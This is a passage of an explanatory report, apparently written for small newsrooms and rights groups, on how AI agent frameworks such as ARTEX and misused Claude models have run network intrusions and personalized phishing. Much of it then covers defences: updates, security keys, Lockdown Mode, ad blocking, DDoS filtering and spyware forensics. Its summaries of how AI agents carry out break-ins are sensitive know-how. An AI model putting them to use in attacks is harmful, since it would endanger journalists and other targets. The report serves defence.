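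In *ARTEX Didn't Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period*, Ghandour (2026) writes for SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organization with its own security lab, that small organizations used to rely on being too small to bother with and that this protection "is gone". That probably goes too far, because somebody still has to turn stolen data into money or intelligence. In one extortion case from October 2026, the victim agreed to pay, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. If a successful attack brings in $2,000 but takes $1,700 of human work to exploit, an attempt with a 5% chance of success is worth only $15, so spending $20 on it no longer pays. AI can also reduce this work, for example by picking out the most sensitive files, so the need for human work may not protect small organizations for long.

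### Why spyware is a partial exception

The main cost of a mercenary spyware attack is a working exploit, which the attacker may lose by using it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an exploit would cost $2 million to replace and that each use carries a 1% risk of exposing it. Each use then costs an average of $20,000 before labor. Cutting labor from $1,000 to $20 lowers the total from $21,000 to $20,020, or less than 5%. In the charity example, the same cut made the attack 98% cheaper. The scarcity of exploits therefore still limits how widely spyware customers can use them, unless AI also makes zero-days much easier to find.

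This exception covers only secret flaws. An attacker who uses a published flaw doesn't risk revealing a secret, and can try it on every phone or website that has missed the update. The kind of phishing used against the Egyptian journalists needs no exploit, so cheap labor could let attackers target many more people with it even if the price of Pegasus never falls.

Ghandour similarly distinguishes ARTEX, which breaks into organizations' networks and online accounts, from spyware that reads messages on a phone. For individual journalists and activists, Ghandour writes, the biggest threats are still commercial spyware, phishing, theft of phone numbers, and phones seized at checkpoints. The Dutch government's yearly threat assessment, NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), reports that Iran continues to spy on critics living in the West, including dissidents and journalists, and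 has used advanced malware to get into their personal devices and accounts. According to its subtitle, AI is accelerating, deepening and broadening the threat, but its summary does not attribute the Iranian campaigns to AI.

### AI-run attacks since autumn 2025

The first well-documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers it linked to the Chinese state used its Claude models against about 30 organizations, mostly large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the models did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

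That campaign depended on a commercial model whose maker could watch for abuse and close accounts. By the following summer, anyone could download a complete intrusion system. A developer published ARTEX in July 2026 for authorized security tests, in which an organization hires people to attack it and report what they find. The user types in a goal, and AI agents (programs that choose and carry out their own next steps) look for weak points and break in. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with several, most often the Chinese model DeepSeek. Attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on October 8, but copies remained, and by early November a scanning firm could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

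*Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (Johnson, 2026) reports on the smaller of two October campaigns that the American security company CrowdStrike has described. A single operator broke into a logistics company and two insurers between October 4 and 9, probably through the same flaw in a widely used login system. Short bursts of machine activity alternated with pauses in which the operator studied the results and adjusted the attack. In the third and most thorough intrusion, the operator decrypted stored passwords and moved into the system that controls the company's accounts, all in one 74-minute session. CrowdStrike thinks the operator probably used a customized version of GLM, an open Chinese AI model, which would mean the attack didn't need the best AI available.

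The other campaign was espionage. Zorz reports that a group CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, which it connects to China, began using ARTEX on October 17 and attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries over the next 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine of them, or less than one in twenty. That is close to the invented rate in the charity example, although CrowdStrike may have missed some intrusions. The group had not used AI tools before, as far as CrowdStrike knows, and its list of targets grew after it started using them. This fairly directly supports Murphy and Stone's prediction that cheaper attacks would reach more victims.

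The evidence for their claim about skill is more mixed. The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Yet the operators in both of CrowdStrike's cases were skilled and intervened often. An analyst at the security firm Flashpoint told Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, that criminals on Russian-language forums have been asking for tutors in the free tools. The analyst is watching for services that run the tools for a fee, which would remove the need to learn them. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months.

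Government agencies issued several warnings in late November and early December 2026. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency with a contribution from its Canadian counterpart, says the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" in federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. It judges that the tools let attackers work faster and against more targets, but have not changed their methods or the flaws they look for. A possible exception is an attack reported by Amazon, in which hackers using a similar tool appear to have discovered a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia.

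Canadian officials handled cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. Italy's cybersecurity agency observed a system of six AI agents, one coordinating the other five, break into large numbers of machines within hours. Switzerland confirmed its first intrusions carried out with help from an AI agent. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency said the country might have to prepare for an "avalanche" of attacks if they became available at bargain prices.

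The best evidence on the overall number of attacks is a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, carried in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most saw sharp increases in October, many between 30% and 100%. Sygnia, an Israeli firm that investigates break-ins, turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had between January and June. But Sophos and Huntress, which also respond to intrusions, recorded no more incidents than a year earlier. Rapid7's count rose by 41% while its number of severe incidents stayed level, and one of its executives was wary of saying that AI-equipped hackers were overwhelming defenders.

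An increase in minor intrusions but not severe ones is roughly what the cost argument predicts, because cheap attempts mostly reach organizations that nobody would have attacked by hand. The survey can't confirm that explanation, because the firms counted incidents without showing which involved AI, and their clients are organizations that can afford to hire them. Security firms also have something to gain from alarming figures, although that makes the flat counts from Sophos and Huntress more credible.

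Small organizations are also exposed through their suppliers. Ghandour describes an attack on ConnectWise, an IT company, in which intruders used its cloud backup service to try to break into the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 customers. One break-in at a supplier can give intruders a route to thousands of customers, including some that would never have been worth attacking individually.

### AI-written phishing

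Mass phishing messages have traditionally been vague because writing a convincing message to one person took time. The attacker had to find out where the recipient worked, whom they trusted and what they were expecting to receive. AI can do this research and writing for every name on a list, so the added risk depends largely on how much the extra detail helps the attacker.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested AI-written messages at four levels of personalization. Participants rated how convincing the messages were on a scale from 0 to 100 and said what they would do with them. The 1,436 ratings averaged 60.2, and participants chose to open the link in 36.9% of responses. The most personalized messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalized ones (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 11.1). Messages at the second level scored only 2.9 points higher than the least personalized ones,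 a difference that could be due to chance.

A gain of 7.6 points is modest, given how widely the individual ratings varied. The effect on what participants said they would do was larger. Each additional level raised the odds that they would choose to open the link by about 28%, which roughly doubles the odds over three steps. That might not justify the hours a person would spend researching each message, but a model can do the research for a few cents, so even a small improvement is worthwhile for an attacker.

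The experiment compared AI-written messages only with one another, so it doesn't show that AI writes better phishing than people do. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared the two by having one group of participants read three emails that a model had written using information about people from social media, and another group read three real phishing emails from an industry database. Both groups also read two harmless emails, and the researchers hid the study's focus on AI so that participants wouldn't look for it. This design measures how suspicious people find a message, but neither experiment recorded what people do in their own inboxes on a busy day, when they may be less careful.

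Reporters may be easier to deceive than these participants, because their job requires them to open documents from strangers. They also publish much of what a model would need to write them a personal message, including their beat, their colleagues' names and often a contact address. Neither study tested journalists, so this is a guess.

### No confirmed AI-run intrusion at a newsroom or rights group

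By early December 2026, no public report appears to have confirmed an AI-run intrusion against a newsroom, a dissident circle or a human rights organization. A few cases come close. Vapor Panda tried common passwords on accounts at US think tanks, but CrowdStrike did not confirm that it got in. Otto reports a link between AI hacking tools and a breach at the College Board, the American nonprofit that runs the SAT, but the College Board is very large, holds millions of students' records and has little in common with a group of exiled activists. The Russian security company Kaspersky described a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which intruders broke in by hand and an AI agent then took over most of the work.

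There may have been few such attacks. The tools spread only in the second half of 2026, and their known users have mostly attacked governments and businesses. But the public record would probably look much the same even if there had been dozens.

Part of the reason is that attacks can become public long after they happen. Attackers targeted Al Jazeera's devices in 2024 and 2025, but the public did not learn of it until October 2026. If an AI agent broke into a rights group's mailbox in September 2026, a report published by December would be unusually fast.

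A small organization may also be unable to tell what happened to it. CISA says the tools use familiar methods, so an AI-run attack looks like an ordinary break-in to the victim. The clearest sign of automation is often speed, such as hundreds of actions in a few minutes, but many small organizations can't see this because they don't keep records of who logged in and when. The October intruder CrowdStrike described relied on programs already on the victims' computers, which left security software with little to recognize.

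Even a group that knows about a breach may not report it. Ghandour writes that most breaches in Southwest Asia and North Africa go unreported because organizations fear for their reputation, lack the records to work out what happened, or have nowhere safe to report it. SMEX's lab looked for ARTEX systems running in the region and found none exposed to the internet. This is only slightly reassuring, because an attacker can run the tool from outside the region.

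The institutions that publish figures mostly serve victims other than civil society organizations. CISA's alert covers government bodies and critical infrastructure, and CrowdStrike's findings come largely from organizations it can observe. During the October surge, a newsroom without a contract would have competed for an investigator's time with companies that Sygnia was already turning away.

AI companies could fill some of this gap, as Anthropic did in 2025, but only for models they run themselves. Anyone can run an open model such as GLM on a private server, and then no AI company can see the attack or warn the victim.

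## Securing phones, accounts and websites in advance

A small newsroom may never find out that an attack on it succeeded, so it has good reason to focus on preventing attacks. A newsroom of twelve people who mostly use their own phones could sensibly start with free steps that stop many kinds of attack, and leave steps that change how people work for later.

### Updates

The first step is to list every phone and computer that staff use for work, note its software version and install any available updates, so that exploits for the flaws they fix will no longer work.

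Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. Google first found parts of it in February 2025, in use by a spyware vendor's customer. Suspected Russian spies had it by that summer, and by the end of the year criminals were using it on fake Chinese finance sites. In January 2024, Apple had already fixed one of the browser flaws the kit used, and the kit does not work on the latest iOS.

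A second kit, DarkSword, was more dangerous when it appeared. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several spyware vendors and suspected state hackers used it from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. It relied partly on zero-days, and Apple did not finish fixing the six flaws it exploited until iOS 26.3, in February 2026. But it worked only on iOS 18.4 to 18.7, so it did not affect people who had already moved to iOS 26.

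In October 2026 the security company Sekoia found code on websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria that could compromise an outdated phone when its user visited the site. Sekoia attributes the campaign to a group linked to Russian foreign intelligence and says that fixes already existed for every flaw the campaign used. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) checked this claim against Apple's security pages and could not find one of the fixes for iOS 16.7. Someone whose iPhone can't be updated beyond iOS 16 should probably replace it, even if the phone shows that it is up to date.

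Old phones may also get fixes late. MacRumors' *iOS 26.7.1 Fixes Vulnerability Used in Targeted Attacks* (2026) reports that on September 28, 2026, Apple fixed a flaw in its graphics code that it believed attackers had used against a small number of people. *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs* (Kovacs, 2026) describes what appears to be the same fix reaching older iPhones in late October. For those four weeks, attackers could study the fix while owners of the older phones could not yet install it.

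Updates are free and take a few minutes, during which the phone can't be used. The main expense is replacing phones that no longer get them. As of November 2026, the iPhone 11 and later models could run the current iOS. Android updates are less predictable because they depend on the manufacturer and sometimes the mobile carrier. An Android phone shows the date of its last security update in its settings, and staff should check that date rather than assume that automatic updates have worked. Chrome updates separately, through the app store.

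No update stops a true zero-day, such as the one used against journalists in the Paragon case.

### Security keys and passkeys

The next step is to make stolen passwords useless by requiring a security key or passkey at login. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or is tapped against a phone. A passkey works the same way but is stored in a phone or password manager. Each holds a secret that it never sends to the site. When someone logs in, the site sends a random challenge, and the key or passkey returns a signature that only its secret could produce. The browser ties that signature to the site's address. A fake page has a different address, so it can't get a valid signature. The one-time codes that the Egyptian journalists used lacked this protection, because a person can type a code into any page.

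In 2022 attackers broke into Twilio, a communications company, by sending its staff links to imitation login pages. Staff at Cloudflare, which protects websites, received very similar messages at about the same time. By Cloudflare's own account, three of them typed in their passwords, but the attackers got no further because the company required security keys. Google, which sells security keys, reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted phishing attacks, while no user who relied only on security keys had fallen victim to one.

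Two security keys per person, at about $30 each, would cost a twelve-person newsroom roughly $720. The second key is a spare, and Apple requires two to protect an account this way. Passkeys are free, but they usually sync through an Apple or Google account, so that account needs the strongest protection. The newsroom should start with whoever administers its email, then protect everyone's personal Apple and Google accounts, then the account that controls its web address.

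Attackers can get around a security key. In May 2025, someone posing as a US State Department employee persuaded Keir Giles, an expert on the Russian military, to create and send app-specific passwords, which are separate passwords for older programs that can't handle a second login step. Citizen Lab reports that these passwords bypassed his multi-factor login. Google spotted and blocked the attack. Its Advanced Protection Program, a free setting for Google accounts, requires a security key or passkey and refuses app-specific passwords.

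Keys also protect only the login. The code Sekoia found took cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, and an intruder may be able to use these to open a mailbox without logging in. A key does not help someone who approves an attacker's login on a genuine sign-in page.

### Lockdown Mode on Apple devices

Apple's Lockdown Mode is a free setting that switches off features spyware often uses to get in. Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, lists the main changes. The phone blocks link previews, most types of message attachment and some web technologies. It rejects invitations to Apple services, and it rejects FaceTime calls from anyone the owner has not called in the past 30 days. It cannot connect to a computer until the owner unlocks it.

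If a phone blocks an attachment, an attacker can't use it to exploit a flaw in the code that would open it. Lockdown Mode can therefore stop some zero-days, which updates cannot do. It mainly restricts Apple's own apps and web pages, so protection against attachments sent through WhatsApp depends largely on WhatsApp.

EFF's *How to: Enable Lockdown Mode on iPhone*, a guide from an American digital rights group, says the mode is available on iPhones, iPads and Macs running software from 2022 or later. Staff have to turn it on separately on each device. With it on, some websites will load badly, and a source's attachment may not open. Apple intends the mode for very few people, but an exiled newsroom probably has several of them. The editor and the reporters on sensitive stories could try it for two weeks to see which parts of their work it disrupts.

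Apple told TechCrunch in March 2026 that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, and it still knew of none in August, according to Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). In MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*, the head of Amnesty International's Security Lab says that he and his colleagues have seen no evidence of a successful attack either. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) adds that Citizen Lab has confirmed that the mode blocked one Pegasus attack and one Predator attack.

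How much this clean record proves depends on how many targeted people use the mode, and Apple does not appear to have published a figure. Suppose investigators have confirmed 100 infected iPhones and the mode does nothing to prevent infection. If 2% of targets had it on, there would still be a 13% chance that none of the 100 phones did, so the record would mean little. If 10% had it on, that chance would be below one in 30,000. The two attacks that Citizen Lab saw fail are better evidence because they don't depend on how many people use the mode.

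The Coruna kit gives up if it detects that Lockdown Mode is on. Its exploits may not work in that mode, or its developers may have thought a cautious target was more likely to expose them. Fear of exposure may be part of the explanation, because the kit also gives up when the user is browsing privately, which does little to stop an exploit. Lockdown Mode protects the phone from Coruna either way, but the developers of another kit could decide to risk exposure. Google recommends Lockdown Mode against DarkSword for anyone who can't update, but that recommendation is not a test result.

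On November 3, 2026, a research team called Calif posted a video that may show the first break-in to an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) reports that the video shows an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode with a jailbreak, which removes the restrictions iOS places on software, and that the jailbreak remains after the phone installs iOS 27.2. The attack began when the phone's user accepted a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's tool for sharing files between nearby devices.

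This does not yet confirm that Lockdown Mode can fail, although Adorno calls it the first confirmation. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* reports that by November 8, Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded. One news site suggested that the video could be fake or that the jailbreak was in place before recording began. Calif had shown a jailbreak of another new iPhone about a week earlier, which makes the claim more believable. If the claim is true, Lockdown Mode has a weakness that a spyware company might also find. The attack would still not be zero-click, and someone who turns off AirDrop and refuses unexpected files would avoid this version.

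### Advanced Protection on Android

Android's nearest equivalent to Lockdown Mode is Advanced Protection, a single switch in Android 16 and later. Google's account program has almost the same name, and a reporter with an Android phone should turn on both. Bagwe reports in The Cyber Express that the groups investigating the Serbian cases urged people at risk to use either Lockdown Mode or Advanced Protection.

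The switch blocks apps from outside approved stores and keeps Google's scan for harmful apps running. It turns off 2G, an old mobile standard whose calls are easier to intercept. On some newer phones it also turns on memory tagging, which stops programs that try to use memory they shouldn't, as many exploits do. In Chrome, it disables a feature that speeds up web pages but has been a frequent source of flaws, so some sites run more slowly.

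Other parts of it are meant to protect a stolen or confiscated phone. While the phone is locked, a new cable connection can charge it but not exchange data. If nobody unlocks the phone for three days, it restarts, and most of its data then stays encrypted until someone enters the passcode. The cable restriction could have made the attack on Slaviša Milanov's phone harder, but he got the phone back too soon for the restart to matter. Someone who has unlocked a phone may be able to turn the protection off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* reports that investigators have since found a new version of NoviSpy on the device of another member of the student movement.

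Advanced Protection has no public record comparable to Lockdown Mode's, so we can be less sure of it, but that doesn't justify leaving it off. Cost may be the bigger obstacle, because many cheap phones never receive a version of Android that includes it.

### Messaging apps

Each messaging app on a phone gives attackers another possible way in. In January 2026 WhatsApp introduced Strict Account Settings, which blocks attachments from people outside the user's contacts, silences calls from unknown numbers, turns off link previews and limits who can add the user to a group. A spyware operator then has fewer ways to make the phone open a file without any action by its owner.

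The setting would not necessarily have protected the lawyer in Pakistan, because a stranger can still send a plain link. It also makes work harder for reporters who depend on tips from strangers. A newsroom can publish one number for tips, keep it on a separate phone and use strict settings everywhere else.

Signal and WhatsApp both let a user connect a laptop to their account. Attackers have tricked people into connecting the attacker's device instead, which then receives the victim's new messages. Both apps list all connected devices, and checking the list takes a few seconds. A PIN on the account makes it harder for someone who has taken over the phone number to register it on another phone.

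### Ad blocking

An ad blocker stops web pages from connecting to any address on its lists of known advertising and tracking servers. A blocker that stopped the first request to Discover-Tech's ad server would have stopped the attack on Al Jazeera. Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends blockers such as uBlock Origin to journalists for this reason. Blocking trackers might also have helped against part of the Sekoia campaign, because the attackers spread their code through a Ukrainian company's visitor-counting tool for a week.

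Google has ended support for the ad blocker uBlock Origin in Chrome on computers. Staff can switch to Firefox, which still supports it, or use the weaker uBlock Origin Lite. Wake Forest University describes three filtering levels for the Lite version. It recommends the strongest for news sites full of advertisements and suggests the weakest for online banking, because stronger filtering breaks more pages.

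A browser extension doesn't affect ads inside other apps, so the simplest remedy is to delete free apps that show ads. The Committee to Protect Journalists explains how to delete the advertising ID on phones with Android 12 or later. Deleting the ID makes the phone harder to single out, though its internet address can still identify it. All of this is free and takes perhaps 15 minutes per person.

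### Separate devices and less data

Intruders will sometimes get past a newsroom's defenses, but the newsroom can limit what they find. A phone used only for one sensitive source has no family photographs or old email, and few apps that an attacker could exploit. A refurbished model that still receives updates might cost $200 to $300. Buying twelve would be expensive for a small newsroom, but two or three that reporters share may be enough.

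The second phone protects a source only if reporters keep it separate from their main phone. If both phones use the same Apple account, messages may appear on both. If the two always travel together, a mobile operator can link them. Reporters tend to find a second phone tiresome, and if they leave it uncharged in a drawer, it will miss updates.

Documents from strangers are a related problem, since reporters can't refuse to open them. Dangerzone, a free program from Freedom of the Press Foundation, opens a document in a sealed-off part of the computer, turns each page into an image and builds a new PDF from the images. The new PDF leaves out any harmful code, but it also loses the links and hidden information that a reporter might have wanted.

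Keeping less data is free but takes some discipline. If messages disappear after a week, someone who seizes the phone or copies its contents finds only the last week's messages, though spyware can also collect new ones while it is running. A newsroom can set a date after each investigation for deleting the notes it no longer needs, and store the rest encrypted and offline. A lawyer should agree to the schedule first, because reporters may need their notes to defend a libel claim, and destroying material after legal proceedings begin can be a crime.

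Staff can carry a nearly empty phone to a border crossing or protest and turn it off completely when a search seems likely. Searchers can extract much less data from a phone that is off than from one that is only locked. These precautions don't help much if the police can force the owner to reveal the passcode.

Against the four documented ways in, the measures would probably have worked as follows.

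| Measure | Zero-click message | Infected ad | Fake login page | Seized phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Possibly in Serbia; not in the Paragon case | Unknown at Al Jazeera | No | Sometimes, if the unlocking tool needs an old flaw |
| Security key or passkey | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lockdown Mode | Probably | Possibly on Apple devices; not on Windows | No | Makes access harder while locked |
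| Advanced Protection | Possibly | Possibly on Android | No | Makes access harder while locked |
| Strict messaging settings | Only in the app concerned | No | Only if the link arrives as an attachment or call | No |
| Ad blocking | No | Yes in the browser, if the ad server is on its list | Sometimes, if the page is on its list | No |
| Separate device, less data | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss |

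"Probably" is a judgment based on how Lockdown Mode works, not on a test against the exploits used in Serbia or by Paragon's customer.

### The website

A news site has to accept visits from anyone, so protecting it depends on separating harmful requests from legitimate ones. The most common attack on such sites is distributed denial of service (DDoS), in which many machines send so many requests that the site stops loading for readers. Cloudflare's Project Galileo and Google's Project Shield filter traffic for civil society groups for free.

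Both work as a reverse proxy, a server that stands between the public and the site. The newsroom changes the settings of its web address so that readers' browsers connect to Cloudflare or Google instead of its own server. The provider answers many requests from stored copies of the pages and spreads a flood of traffic across its global network so that no single machine has to handle it all. It discards requests that look like part of an attack and passes the rest to the newsroom's server. Cloudflare (2026) also describes a web application firewall, which checks each request against rules, for instance to catch a database command typed into a search box.

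Setting up filtering through a provider can take less than a day. The provider can then usually read the traffic it filters, and the site depends on the provider staying online. An attacker who finds the address of the newsroom's own server can bypass the filter, so that server should accept connections only from the provider. Filtering doesn't help readers in a country that blocks the site, as Cuba did with the exiled outlet elTOQUE in December 2025.

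Cloudflare's annual study for February 2025 to January 2026 reports that Project Galileo covers more than 3,400 domains in 120 countries, while Security MEA's *Cloudflare Reports Surge in Cyber Threats to Civil Society* gives the number of countries as more than 130. The study analyzed website attacks on 2,801 of these domains. Cloudflare blocked 38.5 billion malicious requests, 81.7% of them from DDoS attacks. Most of the rest were attempts to find and use flaws in websites. Groups in the project faced these attempts at more than seven times the rate of Cloudflare's other customers.

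Nearly 5% of the 41 billion requests to exiled media sites were malicious, almost four times the rate for media overall. Cloudflare notes that the attacks were concentrated on a few targets, so a typical exiled outlet does not necessarily suffer four times as many attacks. Two attacks, one of 426.8 million requests on elTOQUE and one of 123.4 million on The Moscow Times, which operates from Amsterdam, account for more than a quarter of all malicious requests to exiled media.

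Cloudflare also relies on an uneven comparison in the study when it emphasizes that attacks on civil society last unusually long. It compares all such attacks on its network, about three-quarters of which ended within ten minutes, with only the largest ones on civil society, nearly all of which went on longer. The individual cases are more convincing. The Refugee Council, a British charity, faced 14 bursts over more than a week. Cloudflare believes attackers use the pauses to study its defenses and wait for temporary blocking rules to expire.

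The email figures come from just over 70 participants. Cloudflare identified 1.2 million highly malicious messages to them, 30.2% of which passed standard authentication. These checks only establish whether a message came from the domain it names, so a criminal can pass them by registering a new domain and configuring it properly. Nearly half of the phishing messages used newly registered domains. Cloudflare's own product caught all the messages counted here, so the statistics exclude any it missed.

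Data from one provider's customers is useful for comparing those customers and showing how attacks unfold. It can't show how often civil society in general is attacked, because groups choose to join Project Galileo, some after an attack. It doesn't cover spyware on phones, and because it counts blocked requests rather than harm, it can't show how many sites would have gone offline without protection. Cloudflare also sells these services to other customers and benefits from showing that they are needed. Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026) notes that Cloudflare did not attribute the attacks on exiled media to governments, although they resemble known forms of government harassment.

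### Training and uptake

Few people turn on protection that they have to seek out. Twitter reported that only 2.3% of active accounts used a second login factor in the second half of 2020, and most British charities still don't use one. In 2021, Google instead switched it on for more than 150 million people, and later reported that account break-ins among them had fallen by half. The Twitter and Google figures come from the companies themselves, and neither is specifically about journalists.

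Independent studies have found little benefit from phishing training. Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to about 19,500 employees of a University of California hospital system over eight months. The failure rate was less than two percentage points lower among employees who received training. In a 15-month experiment at a large company, researchers at ETH Zurich found that training shown to people after they clicked on a simulated phishing email did not make them more careful and may have made them less so. Employees in the same experiment who could report a suspicious message with one click spotted new phishing campaigns quickly.

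Reporters who know they have enemies might learn more from security training than hospital staff do, but an hour is probably better spent setting up everyone's security keys together and agreeing on a chat where staff can post anything suspicious. The newsroom can then set its email system to refuse logins without a key, so that account security doesn't depend on staff remembering their training.

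### Common failures

The most damaging failure is leaving one colleague unprotected. Suppose each of twelve phones has a 2% chance of infection in a year, and protection cuts this to 0.2%. If everyone is protected, the chance that at least one phone is infected is about 2.4%. If one person is left out, it rises to about 4.1%. The real increase is probably larger, because an attacker can look for the weakest phone and can read the newsroom's whole group chat from any member's phone. The unprotected colleague may be a freelancer, an accountant or a board member who is not on the staff list. The newsroom can find these people by comparing the members of its chats and shared folders with its list of updated devices.

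People also turn protections off for convenience. Lockdown Mode lets a user exempt a website that won't load properly, and uBlock Origin Lite stays off on any site where the user has disabled it. Each exception seems harmless at the time but stays in place for months. Reviewing the lists of exceptions each month takes a few minutes. Safari on an iPhone also shows whether Lockdown Mode is on for the current page.

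Old login methods are easy to overlook. If an account has a security key but still accepts codes by text message, an intruder can use that method instead. The account's security page lists every accepted login method, along with recovery addresses and app-specific passwords the owner may have forgotten. The newsroom should also look for accounts that belong to people who have left, because nobody is likely to notice a strange login there.

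## Checking for an intrusion and getting help

Suppose the reporter at the exiled newspaper has taken all these precautions and then gets an Apple threat notification on her iPhone. She needs to know whether someone got in and what they could have read. She can't work that out alone, and the few teams that investigate for free have more requests than they can handle.

### What the warning means

Apple calls its threat notifications "high-confidence alerts" but says that its investigations can never be completely certain. As in the Serbian cases, the reporter's alert is evidence of an attempt, not of an infection, and it doesn't identify the attacker or the spyware. Apple keeps its reasons for each alert secret, even from outside groups that help victims, so that attackers can't learn to avoid detection.

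Access Now, whose helpline Apple recommends to people who get these alerts, warns that the alerts often concern attempts made some months earlier. If the reporter gets an alert in August, she may have to think back to her work in the spring.

She should first check that the alert is real, because a fake one would be an effective way to phish her. Apple displays real alerts at the top of the user's account page after sign-in, and she should go to that page herself instead of following a link. A real alert never asks her to click on anything, open a file, install an app, or give her password or a code by email or phone.

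Citizen Lab advises treating any phone that prompts an alert as "presumed-infected". This is a precaution, but people can easily mistake it for a finding. SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) counts 12 alert recipients among the 14 Serbian cases. One is the student with the confirmed Pegasus infection, and SHARE presumes that the other 11 recipients' phones are infected too. The remaining two cases are NoviSpy infections. Citizen Lab described all 14 people as recipients of Apple alerts, but SHARE's breakdown is more detailed and probably correct.

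### The first day

The reporter should contact a helpline from a different device, since spyware on her phone could read the message. She should not wipe the phone. According to Citizen Lab's *Steps to Be Safer After a Possible Targeting*, a factory reset will probably remove the evidence an examiner needs, and some spyware may survive it.

Guides differ on whether people who get a threat alert should update their phone right away. Access Now's list of steps begins with the update. iVerify's *So You've Got an Apple Threat Notification* recommends getting expert help first, because an update or restart can erase both the spyware and its traces. Waiting is also risky. Access Now's *Apple threat notifications and spyware* points out that a phone overwrites data every minute it stays on, and an outdated phone remains open to another attack.

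A reasonable compromise is to back up the phone to a computer, write to Access Now's helpline, and wait for its first reply before updating or restarting the phone. The helpline promises to reply within two hours. If nobody answers, the user can update the phone, because the backup has preserved at least some of the evidence.

Restarting a phone is still a good daily habit. In Kriesel's *Digital security for dangerous times*, Mohammed Al-Maskati, who directs Access Now's helpline, advises people to restart their phones at least twice a day. Some government spyware stays only in temporary memory, so a restart removes it and the attacker has to infect the phone again.

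### Handing over the data

Before helping someone, the helpline sets up a secure channel and checks who they are. Al-Maskati says that some people who ask for help are trying to get into someone else's accounts. A referral from an organization the helpline already trusts makes this check faster, so it helps a newsroom to get to know such an organization before an emergency.

The examiner then needs a copy of data from the phone. Many examiners use the Mobile Verification Toolkit, or MVT, free software that Amnesty International developed for this purpose. It can decrypt an iPhone backup and read records from the system and its apps. On an Android phone, it lists the installed apps and collects diagnostic information over a cable.

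These records can include call histories, text messages and WhatsApp conversations, so the reporter is giving the examiner information about her sources as well as herself. MVT's license forbids using it on data from anyone who has not agreed to the examination, although a police force could ignore the license. Access Now says that investigators should expose as few photos, contacts and conversations as possible when they collect data.

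Before handing over a backup, a reporter should ask who will see the data, especially if she has promised a source complete secrecy, because both of the main groups make exceptions to confidentiality. Access Now may share personal information with trusted partners or technology companies when it considers this strictly necessary. Amnesty International promises in *Get help to combat spyware threats* not to pass on forensic information without permission, unless the law requires it or it is crucial to giving adequate support.

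### What the examiner looks for

An examiner looks through system files, logs and records of which programs ran. MVT does the first check by comparing the phone's records with indicators of compromise, which are details investigators have linked to known spyware, such as a server address or program name. It also sorts the records by date and marks any that match.

If there is a match, the examiner asks what was happening in the reporter's life at the time, such as travel, a meeting with a sensitive source or strange messages. These details can help explain why someone attacked her, but she may remember nothing unusual, particularly after a zero-click attack.

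The reporter could download MVT and run it herself, but the result would be of little use. According to MVT's documentation, public indicators are not enough to establish that a phone is clean, and a reliable check needs indicators that laboratories keep private. A spyware vendor that sees its server on a public list can switch to another server. Commercial scanning apps are further limited because the phone restricts what they can inspect, as it does with any other app. Access Now says the leading spyware vendors test their products against popular detection tools before selling them.

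### Why a clean result is weak evidence

The forensic laboratories do not appear to publish error rates for their checks. To measure how many infections a check misses, a laboratory would need a set of phones known to carry current spyware, and spyware vendors work hard to prevent anyone from assembling one.

An example with invented numbers shows why the error rate matters. A laboratory checks 1,000 activists' phones, 40 of which are infected. Its check finds 60% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of clean phones. It therefore finds 24 infected phones, misses 16 and raises about 10 false alarms. Of the roughly 966 phones it declares clean, 16 are infected, or about 1.7%. A phone's risk of infection was 4% before the check, so a clean result reduces it by a little more than half.

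In this example, the reporter's phone is more likely to be infected than the average activist's because Apple has already warned her. The second column shows what the same check would find if half of all phones that prompt an alert were infected, which is again an invented figure.

| | Activists in general | People with an Apple alert |
|---|---|---|
| Phones checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Infected | 40 | 500 |
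| Infections found | 24 | 300 |
| Infections missed | 16 | 200 |
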